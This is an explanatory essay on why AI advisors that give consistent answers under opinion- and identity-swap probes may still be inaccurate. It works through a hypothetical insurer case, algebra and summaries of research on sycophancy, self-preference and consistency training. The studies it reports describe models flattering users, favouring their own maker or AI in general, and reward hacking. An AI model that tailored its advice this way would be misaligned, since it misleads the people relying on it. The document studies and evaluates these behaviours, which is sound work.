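# Why consistency under counterfactual probes does not show that AI advice is accurate

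## What counterfactual probes test

An AI advisor is an AI system whose recommendations or estimates people ask for and act on. It is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People ask these systems about their quarrels and career plans, and also about AI itself, such as whether a company should let software take over a job or whether a laboratory should speed up because a competitor has. Questions about AI raise a worry about bias, since the advisor is a product of the industry it gives advice about.

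A counterfactual probe is one way to look for such bias. The tester writes two prompts that differ only in a feature that should not affect the right answer, sends both to the advisor and compares the replies. Invariance means that the advisor gives the same answer to both. It is one kind of consistency, which is agreement among an advisor's answers to related prompts. Accuracy is how close the answers are to the truth, measured against something outside the advisor. An advisor can be perfectly invariant and still give inaccurate advice.

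### Delegation advice and racing advice

Delegation advice concerns whether to hand a task or a decision to an AI system. Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, describes a study led by Esade Business School in which researchers put workplace dilemmas to seven models in 15,000 simulations. One dilemma was whether a firm should use technology to automate its workers' jobs or to augment them by keeping the workers and giving them better tools. The researchers expected the choice to vary with the details of each firm, but the models mostly favored augmentation, and rewording the prompt often did not change that preference. The researchers attributed this to training text in which words like "augmentation" have positive associations. Because this bias is against full automation, a tester should not assume that delegation advice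 is biased in a particular direction.

Racing advice concerns whether to develop or adopt AI faster to stay ahead of rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes the case for speed as the risk that a laboratory which slows its research will lose commercial leadership. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued for restraint, calling for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models the decision as a choice of speed from zero (a pause) to one (the maximum).

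*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the trade-off with a game given to language models. In each round, a company either develops safely and advances one step or develops unsafely and advances one and a half. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points but may then lose everything, and the probability of that loss rises with the winner's share of unsafe rounds. In the middle risk setting the maximum probability is 60%, so a winner who played unsafely half the time has a 30% chance of ending with nothing. The researchers also found that models could be inconsistent even when no user had offered an opinion. Changing how a model had to express its choice could change its later moves, though the rules stayed the same.

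### Grounds for suspecting flattery or favouritism

Researchers call AI advice sycophantic when it shifts toward what the user wants to hear. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 models affirmed users' actions 50% more than humans did. In their two experiments, with 1,604 participants in total, people rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. Developers train models partly on what users like, so they have a commercial reason not to reduce sycophancy.

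Users may well notice the flattery and trust the advisor anyway. Participants in an experiment by Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, judged AI advisors more sycophantic than human ones and also more trustworthy. (Their donations, the decision at stake in that experiment, came out the same with either kind of advisor or with none.)

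Advice shows favouritism when it is biased toward the advisor itself, its maker or AI in general. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) tested for the last of these in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* by asking 11 models to estimate salaries from US labour filings. They took 495 pairs of closely matched jobs, one in AI and one outside it, and swapped only the job titles. The AI title raised the predicted salary by about 10%, while the real salaries in those pairs differed by less than 3%. An advisor with the same bias might overrate an AI system in a question about delegation, but that would need to be tested separately.

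### How to build and score a probe

In a hypothetical case, an insurer's staff decide claims and get 6% of them wrong. The insurer asks an advisor whether an AI system should decide the claims instead, and what error rate to expect from it.

An opinion probe changes what the user says they believe or want. The tester writes a base prompt with the kind of claims, a description of the AI system, its track record and the question. The tester then makes two copies and adds a sentence of the same length to each, with the user keen on the change in one and sceptical in the other. The copies are otherwise identical. The added sentence must carry no evidence. "I have my doubts" is only an opinion, but "I have my doubts, because it failed at another insurer" adds a fact that ought to change the estimate. A fact-change test instead varies a relevant fact on purpose, so that the right answer changes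 in a known way.

A third copy with a neutral user helps show which of the other copies shifted the answer. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) tested 13 assistants on 38 contested topics with neutral, agreeing and disagreeing users. Their scoring separates positions that an assistant takes whoever is asking from positions that follow the user. Over five-turn conversations, the median rate of sycophancy was 50% when the simulated user asked for the assistant's opinion and 79% when the user argued a side without asking. An insurer that adds only one polite sentence of enthusiasm is testing the assistant under fairly light pressure.

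An identity probe changes who gives the advice or who would receive the task, but keeps the stated track record the same. The insurer's tester would name the advisor's own maker as the supplier of the claims system in one prompt and a rival company in the other. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) varied both the advisor's stated identity and the model behind the product. Posing as a software executive, they asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to rate a security product on a seven-point scale. The product ran on GPT in some prompts and on Google's Gemini in others. The instructions told GPT-4o either that it was ChatGPT or that it was Gemini.

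With the ChatGPT label, the GPT-powered product scored 5.74 and the Gemini-powered one 5.62. With the Gemini label, the order reversed, to 5.60 and 5.88. A better Gemini engine would explain a fixed gap between the products, but not one that changes sign with the label. The differences are small, but the label shifted the ratings in the same direction in all 12 such comparisons, which covered hiring, security software and a hospital chatbot. Eleven of those shifts were statistically significant.

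The same researchers found by accident that a model can pass an identity probe simply because it doesn't know which model it is. In a word-sorting task on the ChatGPT website, GPT-4o matched its own name with good words and Claude's with bad ones about 90% of the time. Through the API, the connection that programmers use, it did so 51% of the time, which is chance level. The API version had no information about which model it was, and the preference returned when one line stating its identity was added. An identity probe therefore has to include the advisor's identity, unless the website or app people will use already supplies it.

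To score a numerical estimate, the tester subtracts one answer from the other. For a yes-or-no recommendation, the tester calculates the share of pairs in which the recommendation flips. An advisor may answer the same prompt differently from one time to the next, but this noise averages out over many answers, so the tester sends each version several times in fresh conversations. The tester also decides beforehand how large a difference counts as a failure. The advisor passes if changing the opinion or the name changes the answer by less than that.

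### Both sides of a quarrel: the ELEPHANT test

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for flattery in personal advice, includes a large opinion probe. It draws on a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask other readers whether they behaved badly. The researchers took 1,591 posts in which readers had judged the writer not at fault, and had GPT-4o retell each story from the side of the other party, the one at fault. They gave each model both versions separately and told it to answer only whether the writer was at fault.

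This probe changes the narrator but keeps the quarrel the same. The verdict on the quarrel should not change, so a model that clears one narrator should blame the other. The score is the share of pairs in which the model clears both. It averaged 48% across 11 models, which the researchers ran between March and September 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash had the lowest rate, at 15%. GPT-5 scored 22%, GPT-4o 40%, and the small open model Llama-3-8B 68%.

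Four combinations of replies are possible, and the scoring rule treats only one of them as flattery.

| Reply to the party whom readers cleared | Reply to the party at fault | Counts as flattery? | Verdicts that match the readers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at fault | At fault | No | Both |
| Not at fault | Not at fault | Yes | First only |
| At fault | At fault | No | Second only |
| At fault | Not at fault | No | Neither |

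The last row is odd because a model that blamed the wronged party and cleared the wrongdoer in every pair would have a flattery score of zero. The rule suits its purpose, since such a model isn't siding with the user, but it doesn't measure whether the verdicts are any good.

In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) repeated the test in spring 2026 on newer models, using 1,000 of the pairs. They sent the prompts through both the API and the websites that ordinary users see.

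| Model | Clears both sides, API | Clears both sides, consumer website |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

Three of the four models flattered more on the website, while DeepSeek's flattered far less there. Passing the test through one route is therefore weak evidence that a model would pass through the other, so the insurer's tester should use the route the insurer's managers will use. Klem and Peters also ran each website prompt three times, and in about 9% of cases the three runs did not all lead to the same classification.

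ELEPHANT also scores single replies on whether they validate the user's feelings, hedge or accept the user's framing. *FIGS* (2026) objects that these three scores count warmth as sycophancy, but grants that the paired test more directly targets endorsement that depends on the user. That seems right, and it is a good reason to prefer pairs. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports that leading models now almost always pass an older set of probes, which checks whether a model mirrors opinions, backs down when challenged or accepts false premises, with failure rates so close to zero that the set no longer distinguishes between them.

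### The factual part and the value part

The forum's verdicts are the opinions of one online community, and Klem and Peters warn against treating them as moral truth. Advice about AI is easier to check in one respect, because part of it concerns plain fact. An audit can settle how often the system will err, and accuracy applies to that question. An audit can't settle how much an error matters, because that depends on what the insurer owes its customers and what it would do with the money it saved.

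The expected harm is the error rate times the harm per error. Suppose clerks have an error rate of 6% and the advisor estimates the AI's at 4%. An insurer that minds a machine's mistake as much as a clerk's will prefer the machine. A second insurer counts each machine mistake double, perhaps because customers find it harder to contest, so it compares 8 with 6 and keeps its clerks. The two insurers agree on the facts, and neither has made a mistake. An insurer that expects large savings might even accept a machine that errs more often than its clerks. A tester can't tell from the recommendation alone how much of it rests on the estimated error rate and how much on these preferences, so the tester should ask for the estimate separately.

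Racing advice likewise depends on both facts and values. The chance that a rival takes the lead and the chance that haste causes a serious failure are factual matters, even if they are hard to measure. How bad either outcome would be is a question of value.

### The insurer's four prompts

The insurer's tester combines the two probes in four prompts. The user is either keen or sceptical, and the claims system comes from either the advisor's maker or a rival, but its track record is the same in every prompt. Each time, the advisor estimates an error rate of 4% and recommends delegation. It passes both probes, and because its answers don't differ, the tester doesn't have to decide whether a difference is noise or small enough to tolerate.

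The insurer hands over its claims. A later audit finds that the AI system gets 9% of them wrong.

The audit's figure is the reference answer, meaning an answer known from outcomes, records or construction that a tester can score the advice against. The signed error is the advisor's estimate minus the true value, here 4 − 9 = −5 percentage points. For every 10,000 claims, the insurer expected 400 mistakes instead of its staff's 600, but got 900. The signed error is −5 in each of the four answers. An error that has the same direction and size in the answers to all the prompts being compared is a shared skew, and it cancels out when the tester subtracts one answer from another.

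## Why an error common to every prompt escapes the test

### The parts of an answer

A little algebra shows why the error cancels. Each of the advisor's answers is a sum of five parts:

A = T + b + s·u + p·d + e

A is the answer, T is the true value and b is the shared skew. The user's opinion, u, is +1 for a keen user and −1 for a sceptical one, and s is the number of percentage points by which that opinion moves the answer. The tester sets d to +1 when the advisor's own maker sells the claims system and to −1 when a rival sells it, and p is the size of the advisor's response to the supplier. The noise, e, averages zero.

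An opinion probe subtracts the sceptical user's answer from the keen user's, with the supplier unchanged:

(T + b + s + p·d + e₁) − (T + b − s + p·d + e₂) = 2s + (e₁ − e₂)

The true value T, the shared skew b and the response to the supplier appear in both answers, so they cancel when one answer is subtracted from the other. An identity probe leaves 2p plus noise in the same way. The result is the same whether b is −5 or −50. Probes are easy to run because T cancels too, so the tester doesn't need to know the true error rate.

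In the insurer's case, T is 9, b is −5, and s, p and e are 0, so every answer is 4 and every difference is 0. The true 9% is worse than the clerks' 6%, so if the insurer minds both kinds of mistake equally, the recommendation to delegate is wrong for all four prompts.

A second hypothetical advisor has no skew, but its estimate changes with the prompt. The estimate falls by 1 point when the user is keen (s = −1) and by half a point when the prompt names the advisor's maker (p = −0.5).

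| Prompt | First advisor's estimate | Signed error | Second advisor's estimate | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen user, own maker | 4% | −5 | 7.5% | −1.5 |
| Keen user, rival | 4% | −5 | 8.5% | −0.5 |
| Sceptical user, own maker | 4% | −5 | 9.5% | +0.5 |
| Sceptical user, rival | 4% | −5 | 10.5% | +1.5 |

The second advisor fails both probes, by 2 points and by 1. But all its estimates are above 6%, so it correctly advises the insurer to keep its clerks every time. A tester who chose between the two advisors on their probe results would choose the wrong one. The second advisor's inconsistency would still matter if the true error rate were 6.5%. It would then tell a keen user that its maker's system would get 5% wrong, and the insurer would delegate by mistake.

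A shared skew changes the recommendation only when it moves the estimate across the 6% line. With a skew of −2, the first advisor would have estimated 7% and recommended the clerks. A pass is therefore less worrying when the estimate is far from the point where the decision changes, provided the tester has some reason, independent of the test, to think the skew is small.

More analysis of the four answers won't reveal the skew, because their average is the true rate plus the skew (T + b), here 4%. A true rate of 4% with no skew gives that average, and so does a true rate of 9% with a skew of −5 points, or 2% with a skew of +2 points. To tell these cases apart, the tester needs a number from a source other than the advisor.

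The formula assumes that the skew is equal in all the prompts. If it varies, the probe detects the uneven part. Suppose the advisor underestimates its maker's error rate by 5 points and a rival's by 3. The identity probe then shows the 2-point difference but not the average error of 4 points. It would also miss a bias in favour of AI in general, like the one Trabelsi and colleagues found in salary estimates, because both suppliers sell an AI system.

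The insurer's skew could have come from the prompts. If the supplier measured its track record on simple claims, all four prompts contain the same overly favorable figure, and an advisor that reasons well from it will still estimate too low. The skew could also have come from training, as with the models that recommended augmentation to almost every firm.

If two answers to the same question differ by 2 points, at least one of them is wrong by 1 point or more, because the question has only one true answer. Two answers that agree could both be exactly right, or both be wrong by any amount.

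### Asking the same question again

A cautious manager might ask the advisor a hundred times and take the average. This gets rid of the noise but leaves the skew.

Take an advisor that responds to neither opinion nor supplier. The average of n answers is T + b + ē, where ē is the average of the n noise terms. Its error is b + ē, and the square of that is b² + 2bē + ē². The middle term averages out to zero because ē does. If the noise in each answer is independent and has variance σ², the last term averages σ²/n. The mean squared error is therefore

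b² + σ²/n

which gets closer to b² as n grows but never falls below it. The square root of this quantity gives a typical error in percentage points. The table compares the insurer's advisor, with some noise added (σ = 2), with a much noisier advisor that has no skew (σ = 6).

| Answers averaged | Typical error, skew of −5 and little noise | Typical error, no skew and much noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4 points | 6.0 points |
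| 4 | 5.1 points | 3.0 points |
| 36 | 5.0 points | 1.0 point |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 0.6 points |

On a single answer the skewed advisor looks slightly better. After 100 answers its error is about eight times as large as the other's.

Repetition can also make the manager overconfident. The average of 100 answers from the skewed advisor has a standard error of 0.2 points, so the usual 95% interval runs from about 3.6% to 4.4%. That interval estimates the advisor's average answer, and the true rate of 9% is far outside it. Repetition still helps with the probe, because with 100 answers to each version, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.3 points, small enough for a real difference of 1 point to stand out.

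### What a pass is worth

Passing is still evidence of accuracy, and Bayes' rule gives its strength. The figures in the following example are invented. Suppose that, before running any probes, a tester assigns a probability of 0.5 to an advisor being accurate, 0.3 to it responding to opinion or identity, and 0.2 to it having the same skew on every prompt but no such response. An advisor with both faults counts as one that responds. An accurate or skewed advisor passes with probability 0.95, since noise sometimes causes a false failure. An advisor that responds to opinion or identity passes with probability 0.10, when its response falls below the tester's threshold.

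Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the chance of passing and divides by the total, which here is 0.695.

| Kind of advisor | Before the probes | Chance of passing | Product | After a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.475 | 0.68 |
| Responds to opinion or identity | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.030 | 0.04 |
| Shared skew | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.190 | 0.27 |

Passing the probes raises the probability that the advisor is accurate from 0.50 to 0.68, entirely because it nearly rules out an advisor that responds to opinion or identity. The odds of an accurate advisor against a skewed one stay at 2.5 to 1. The probability of a shared skew also rises, from 0.20 to 0.27, so a tester who was mainly worried about skew has more reason to worry after the pass.

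More probes of the same type soon stop helping. A second, independent pass raises the probability of accuracy to 0.71. Even if the tester could rule out any response to opinion or identity, the probability would rise no higher than 0.5 ÷ 0.7, also about 0.71.

A failed probe raises the probability that the advisor responds to opinion or identity from 0.30 to about 0.89. Probes are therefore much better for identifying advisors to reject than for justifying reliance on those that pass.

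The result also depends on the starting probabilities. A tester who starts with 0.3 for accurate, 0.3 for responsive and 0.4 for skewed ends up with 0.41 for accurate and 0.55 for skewed after the advisor passes the same test. Whether this tester or the more optimistic one is closer to the truth depends partly on what led the advisor to pass the test.

### Training an advisor to repeat its own answer

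An advisor might pass the test because it weighs the evidence well and ignores the rest, or because its developer trained it to pass. Consistency training teaches a model to respond to a prompt containing an irrelevant cue as it would without the cue. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for making such training a general goal. They define a function that scores a group of answers by how well they fit together. Developers can often apply it without knowing the correct answers. For sycophancy, a pair of matching answers scores 0 and a mismatched pair scores −1. An advisor that answered 4% to every question about error rates would get the best possible score.

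Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested two versions on Google models. The first, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), has three steps:

1. The model answers a clean prompt, such as a multiple-choice science question.
2. The researchers add a cue to the same question, such as a user who says they like answer A, where A is wrong.
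3. They train the model to give its answer from step 1 when it gets the prompt from step 2.

The second version, activation consistency training (ACT), trains the model so that its internal activations on the prompt with the cue match those on the clean prompt.

The researchers then tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They measured how often each model avoided a wrong answer that the user had suggested, and how often it answered correctly when the user suggested no answer. These are the results for BCT.

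| Model | Avoids the user's wrong answer, before | After | Correct on clean questions, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 61.0% | 61.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 76.9% | 78.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 65.9% | 66.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 81.4% | 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 90.3% | 89.1% |

Sycophancy fell in every model, by 10 to 13 points in the four Gemma models and by 3 in Gemini, which was less sycophantic to begin with. Accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly in the Gemma models. It fell by about a point in Gemini, though the confidence intervals overlap. ACT reduced sycophancy by similar amounts, but accuracy fell by more than 2 points in both the smallest model and Gemini.

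This is evidence against the simplest worry, that a model becomes consistent by becoming worse. The training should also make advice more accurate for users who start with a wrong opinion, because they now get the answer a neutral user would get. But a neutral user of the smallest model got wrong answers to 39% of the exam questions before training and 38% after. In the formula, s shrank while b hardly changed.

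The quality of the copied answers strongly affects the model's accuracy. For comparison, Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older and weaker OpenAI model, and Gemini's accuracy on clean questions dropped from 90.3% to 66.4%. Training a model on its own answers avoids that loss, but the method doesn't identify which of those answers are wrong. Irpan and colleagues state that the method assumes the model already behaves well on the clean prompt. For their experiments on jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request, they kept only the cases in which the model had refused the plain request.

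### When the repeated answer is wrong

In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer a prompt containing the user's opinion as it would have answered without that opinion. The model wrote its own reply to the prompt with the opinion. A frozen copy of the original model, given the prompt without it, then scored how likely each word of that reply was, and training pushed the model toward the likelier words. Across three models, the rate of choosing the user's wrong answer fell from 15.4% to 8.1%, compared with 11.2% under ordinary BCT.

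Han and colleagues also report how much more often the model picks the suggested answer when the prompt includes the user's opinion than when the prompt is clean. Subtracting that increase from the overall rate gives how often the model picks the same wrong answer when no one has suggested it.

| Model | Picks the wrong answer when the user suggests it, before | After | Picks it when no one suggests it, before | After |
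|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.5% | 8.6% | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| Nemotron-30B | 18.8% | 8.9% | 5.5% | 5.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 10.9% | 6.7% | 5.3% | 5.5% |

The training removed most of the opinion's effect but left the rest of the error almost unchanged. The researchers paired each exam question with each of its three wrong answers in turn, so the remaining rate of about 6% per wrong answer means that Qwen3-8B gets roughly 18% of the clean questions wrong. An opinion probe would miss those mistakes, and their share of the remaining mistakes grows as the training works better. The researchers say that their method adds no new knowledge.

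They also found that using BCT against sycophancy lowered gpt-oss-20b's scores by 15 to 35 points on tests of science, mathematics and following instructions, while their own method kept the model within about 7 points of its original scores. Accuracy held steady in Irpan and colleagues' results, but it may not with another model or training run.

Some of the answers that a model learns to repeat are plainly wrong. For two of the three models, Han and colleagues used all 14,222 training pairs for BCT after checking that the copied answers were in a valid format, with no filter for correctness. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, counted such errors in one part of their training data. They trained two small models on 1,213 questions, and in 239 of these the user's suggestion was correct. The model's own clean answer,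 which BCT used as the target, disagreed with the correct suggestion on 144 of the 239 questions for Gemma and on 114 for Llama. On those questions BCT trained the model to keep a wrong answer when the user had offered the right one. (Correct suggestions lost about as much influence as wrong ones under all four methods that the researchers tried.)

Gupta and colleagues trained Gemma with a method that rewards the model for choosing the suggested letter equally often with and without the suggestion. Afterwards, Gemma answered "D" to 54% of the questions when no one had suggested anything. In the extreme case, a model that always answers "D" will appear to resist every user who suggests A, B or C. The method had seemed to carry over best to types of cue that the training had not included, but once the researchers allowed for the preference for "D", its result on Gemma was close to BCT's. On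 Llama it kept a clear lead, so the advantage there was probably real.

The same experiments suggest that an advisor could pass the test and still flatter users in some prompts. The researchers placed the cue before the question during training. When they moved it to the end of the prompt, ACT and a related method reduced the models' tendency to follow a wrong cue by less than a tenth. The insurer's tester should therefore try the user's opinion both before and after the question, since an advisor might have learned to ignore it in only one position.

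### Faults that consistency training can strengthen

So far the clean answer has been wrong about facts, but a model's fault can also be sycophancy itself. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) warn that "consistency is not the same as correctness." They deliberately gave open models one of several faults, including sycophancy, and then applied consistency training. To produce sycophancy, they trained models on arithmetic problems in which the user proposed a correct answer and the model confirmed it. These models then tended to confirm incorrect answers as well.

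ACT raised the rate of sycophancy in these models by 18.8 points on average, with increases in 18 of 20 runs. BCT raised it by 10 points, but the results varied so much that this could be chance. The same two methods cut reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, by about 55 and 49 points. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens habits that are stable across prompts and weakens erratic ones. The sycophantic replies followed a fixed pattern of approval and praise, while the reward hacking took many forms.

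Irpan and colleagues, who reported a fall in sycophancy, began with models whose clean answers were mostly free of flattery, so training spread a good habit, whereas Africa and Mani began with models whose clean answers often contained the fault already. The increase was also concentrated in base models, which have not yet been trained to be assistants. In the Llama models that had been, sycophancy changed by only −0.2 points on average. The insurer would be using a finished assistant, so these results are weak evidence that consistency training has made its advisor more flattering. They are better evidence that the outcome depends on how the model behaved before consistency training.

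Pres and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They note that a model can satisfy a consistency measure with unhelpful answers, for instance by being so cautious that it never contradicts itself, and they recommend combining consistency training with direct rewards for good answers. They add that a model can't check its stated confidence against its actual accuracy without an outside source of correct answers. The combined training could reduce the shared skew, but the improvement would come from the correct answers, and a tester who sees only that the model passed can't tell whether the developer used any.

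A tester may not know that an advisor has had this kind of training. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a model with BCT only against jailbreaks also made it less sycophantic. An advisor could therefore do well on opinion probes even if its developer never trained it on users' opinions.

Suppose that developers apply consistency training to all three kinds of advisor in the earlier calculation and that it works perfectly. The 30% that used to respond to opinion or identity now repeat their clean answers. If those answers are accurate for two thirds of these advisors and skewed for the other third, the training raises the share of all advisors that are accurate from 50% to 70%, and the remaining 30% are skewed. But every advisor now has the same 0.95 chance of passing, so the probability that an advisor is accurate is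 0.70 both before the probes and after a pass.

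## What consistency has been found to say about accuracy

Algebra shows that an advisor can pass every probe and still be wrong, but not how often this happens. Researchers have measured that by giving AI models questions with known answers, repeating or rewording each question, and recording both how consistent the answers are and how many are right. The studies below don't vary the user's opinion or the supplier's name, so their percentages may not apply exactly to the insurer's probes, but they give a rough idea of how strongly a pass indicates accuracy.

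### Wrong answers that stay the same

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 200 finance questions from each of four sets. Three sets came from multiple-choice exams for investment professionals, and the fourth asked for calculations from financial tables. The researchers had another model rewrite each question in up to ten ways, such as paraphrasing it, translating it or reordering the options, and produce three variants for each way. They scored how closely the answers to the original question and its three variants agreed, from 0 (all different) to 1 (all the same), and counted 0.8 or more as consistent.

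| | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Inconsistent | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |
| All | 21,156 | 2,014 | 8.7% |

Of the 2,014 wrong answers, 60% were consistent, so a tester who looked only for answers that vary would miss 60% of the mistakes. Still, 94% of the consistent answers were right. The 23,170 observations come from just 800 questions, so a question that a model gets wrong can appear in the table many times. This makes the percentages less certain than they would be if each observation came from a different question.

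The share of wrong answers that were consistent also depends on the subject. It was 48% on the easiest exam and 83% on the calculation questions, so the 60% figure could be far off for insurance claims.

Zhang and colleagues also report that in 77.7% of the consistent errors, the model gave the identical wrong answer to every variant. They read this as a fixed preference for that answer, which a majority vote can't correct. But the 77.7% probably reflects how many of the errors came from multiple-choice questions. When only three of four multiple-choice answers match, the agreement score is 0.59, so a score of 0.8 requires all four to match. The number of identical cases, 942, is also exactly the number of consistent errors in the three multiple-choice sets. Even so, a stricter threshold can't remove errors where the model gives the same answer every time.

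Some tools for catching AI mistakes rely on the assumption that wrong answers vary. To calculate semantic entropy, for example, a tester samples several answers to one question, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tried semantic entropy on four open models answering trivia and science questions. They called an error self-consistent if the model's preferred answer and 15 further samples all had the same wrong meaning.

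Each detector's score is the chance that it rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so guessing scores 0.5. Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied, but only between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors, where the model repeats the same wrong answer. This failure is partly true by definition, because semantic entropy measures how much answers vary and self-consistent errors don't vary. Some right answers do vary, which makes them look more suspicious than the repeated wrong ones and can push the score below 0.5.

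Asking the model whether its own answer was true worked somewhat better, with scores of 0.53 to 0.75. Tan and colleagues trained detectors on the models' internal activations, using answers already marked right or wrong. These detectors scored 0.75 to 0.86, but an insurer that uses a commercial chatbot can't see those activations.

Tan and colleagues compared Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The larger models made far fewer errors that varied when a question was repeated, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. If the same holds for today's much larger models, a better advisor will make fewer mistakes, but repeating a question will reveal a smaller share of them.

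### Reading an eye chart

In *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026) tested four chatbots on eye charts made up of the letter E turned left, right, up or down. On four of the charts, all 61 letters faced the same way. A chatbot that reads such a chart consistently will report the same direction for every letter, even if that direction is wrong.

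The researchers used two prompts, one with a rule for working out the direction. These results are for the chatbots' faster mode. The last column also covers two charts with mixed directions.

| Chatbot | Gave one direction for a whole uniform chart | Gave the same main direction under both prompts | Letters read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 100% | 92% | 97.0% |
| Claude | 100% | 100% | 76.3% |
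| Grok | 98% | 42% | 64.1% |
| Gemini | 96% | 75% | 43.0% |

All four chatbots would have passed a check for agreement within each chart, even though Gemini misread more than half the letters. Gemini read the right-facing chart well but correctly read 0% of the upward letters and 1.4% of the downward ones. In 59% of its errors, it said the letter faced right.

Claude's result is closer to the insurer's problem. Claude gave the same main answer for each uniform chart under both prompts, but it read none of the upward letters correctly and mostly reported that they faced down. Comparing the two prompts would not have exposed the error, because Claude made it under both.

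This is one visual task, and the researchers didn't always record which version of a chatbot they used. The results are weak evidence of how often chatbots give wrong advice, but they show that a product in everyday use can be almost perfectly consistent while making a large error.

### What a consistent answer adds to the odds

Consistency is still some evidence of accuracy. In the finance study, the odds of error were about eight times as high for inconsistent answers as for consistent ones. A firm that kept only the consistent answers would cut its error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%, but would have to set aside a tenth of the answers.

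In the same counts, about 92.5% of the right answers and 60.2% of the wrong ones were consistent. By Bayes' rule, consistency multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 92.5 ÷ 60.2, or about 1.5. A tester who thinks an answer is 50% likely to be right should raise that estimate to 61% if the answer is consistent. If it is inconsistent, the tester should make a much larger change, down to 16%.

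Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured agreement among repeated answers to the same prompt. Graduate students collected 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions, asking a model each question 50 times. Ding compared the share of answers that matched the most common one with whether that answer was right. The rank correlation was positive in all 12 combinations of model, prompt and test, but ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59. (A correlation of 1 means that two rankings match perfectly, and 0 means no relationship.)

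Ding also reports error rates for cases where at least 80% of the answers matched. The table lists some of these rates alongside the finance result, with the factor by which agreement multiplies the odds of a right answer. GPQA is a four-option test of graduate-level science.

| Model and test | Wrong overall | Wrong when consistent | Odds of being right multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, finance | 8.7% | 5.8% | 1.5 |
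| GPT-4.1, GPQA | 52% | 48% | 1.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step, GPQA | 42% | 28% | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, 48 GPQA questions | 42% | 36% | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 48 GPQA questions | 37% | 20% | 2.3 |

A factor of 2.3 would raise a probability from 50% to 70%, and a factor of 1.2 would raise it only to 54%. The two Claude results come from a small follow-up with ten answers per question, so the gap between them could easily change with more data.

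GPT-4.1 repeated its own answers more often than a smaller GPT-4.1 model but was slightly less accurate. Ding suggests that training after the initial phase may concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right, but didn't test this explanation. The GPT-4.1 models date from 2025, and some GPQA questions may have faulty answer keys, so the high error rates aren't a reliable guide to current AI advisors.

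Some of the agreement came from the order of the answer options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer had the same content in every order for only 35% of 48 questions. A model can therefore give the same answer to fifty repetitions of one prompt because that option is always in the same place. The insurer's tester would have a similar problem if every prompt listed "delegate" first.

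### When the more consistent model is less accurate

Comparisons between models give mixed results. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compared accuracy with the share of answers that stayed the same when the researchers paraphrased the question.

 

Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.51). Among larger models, the correlation was strongly positive (0.79). The smaller models can be consistent for the same reason as the Gemma model that had learned to answer "D", since a model that answers from a fixed habit gives the same answer however the question is paraphrased.

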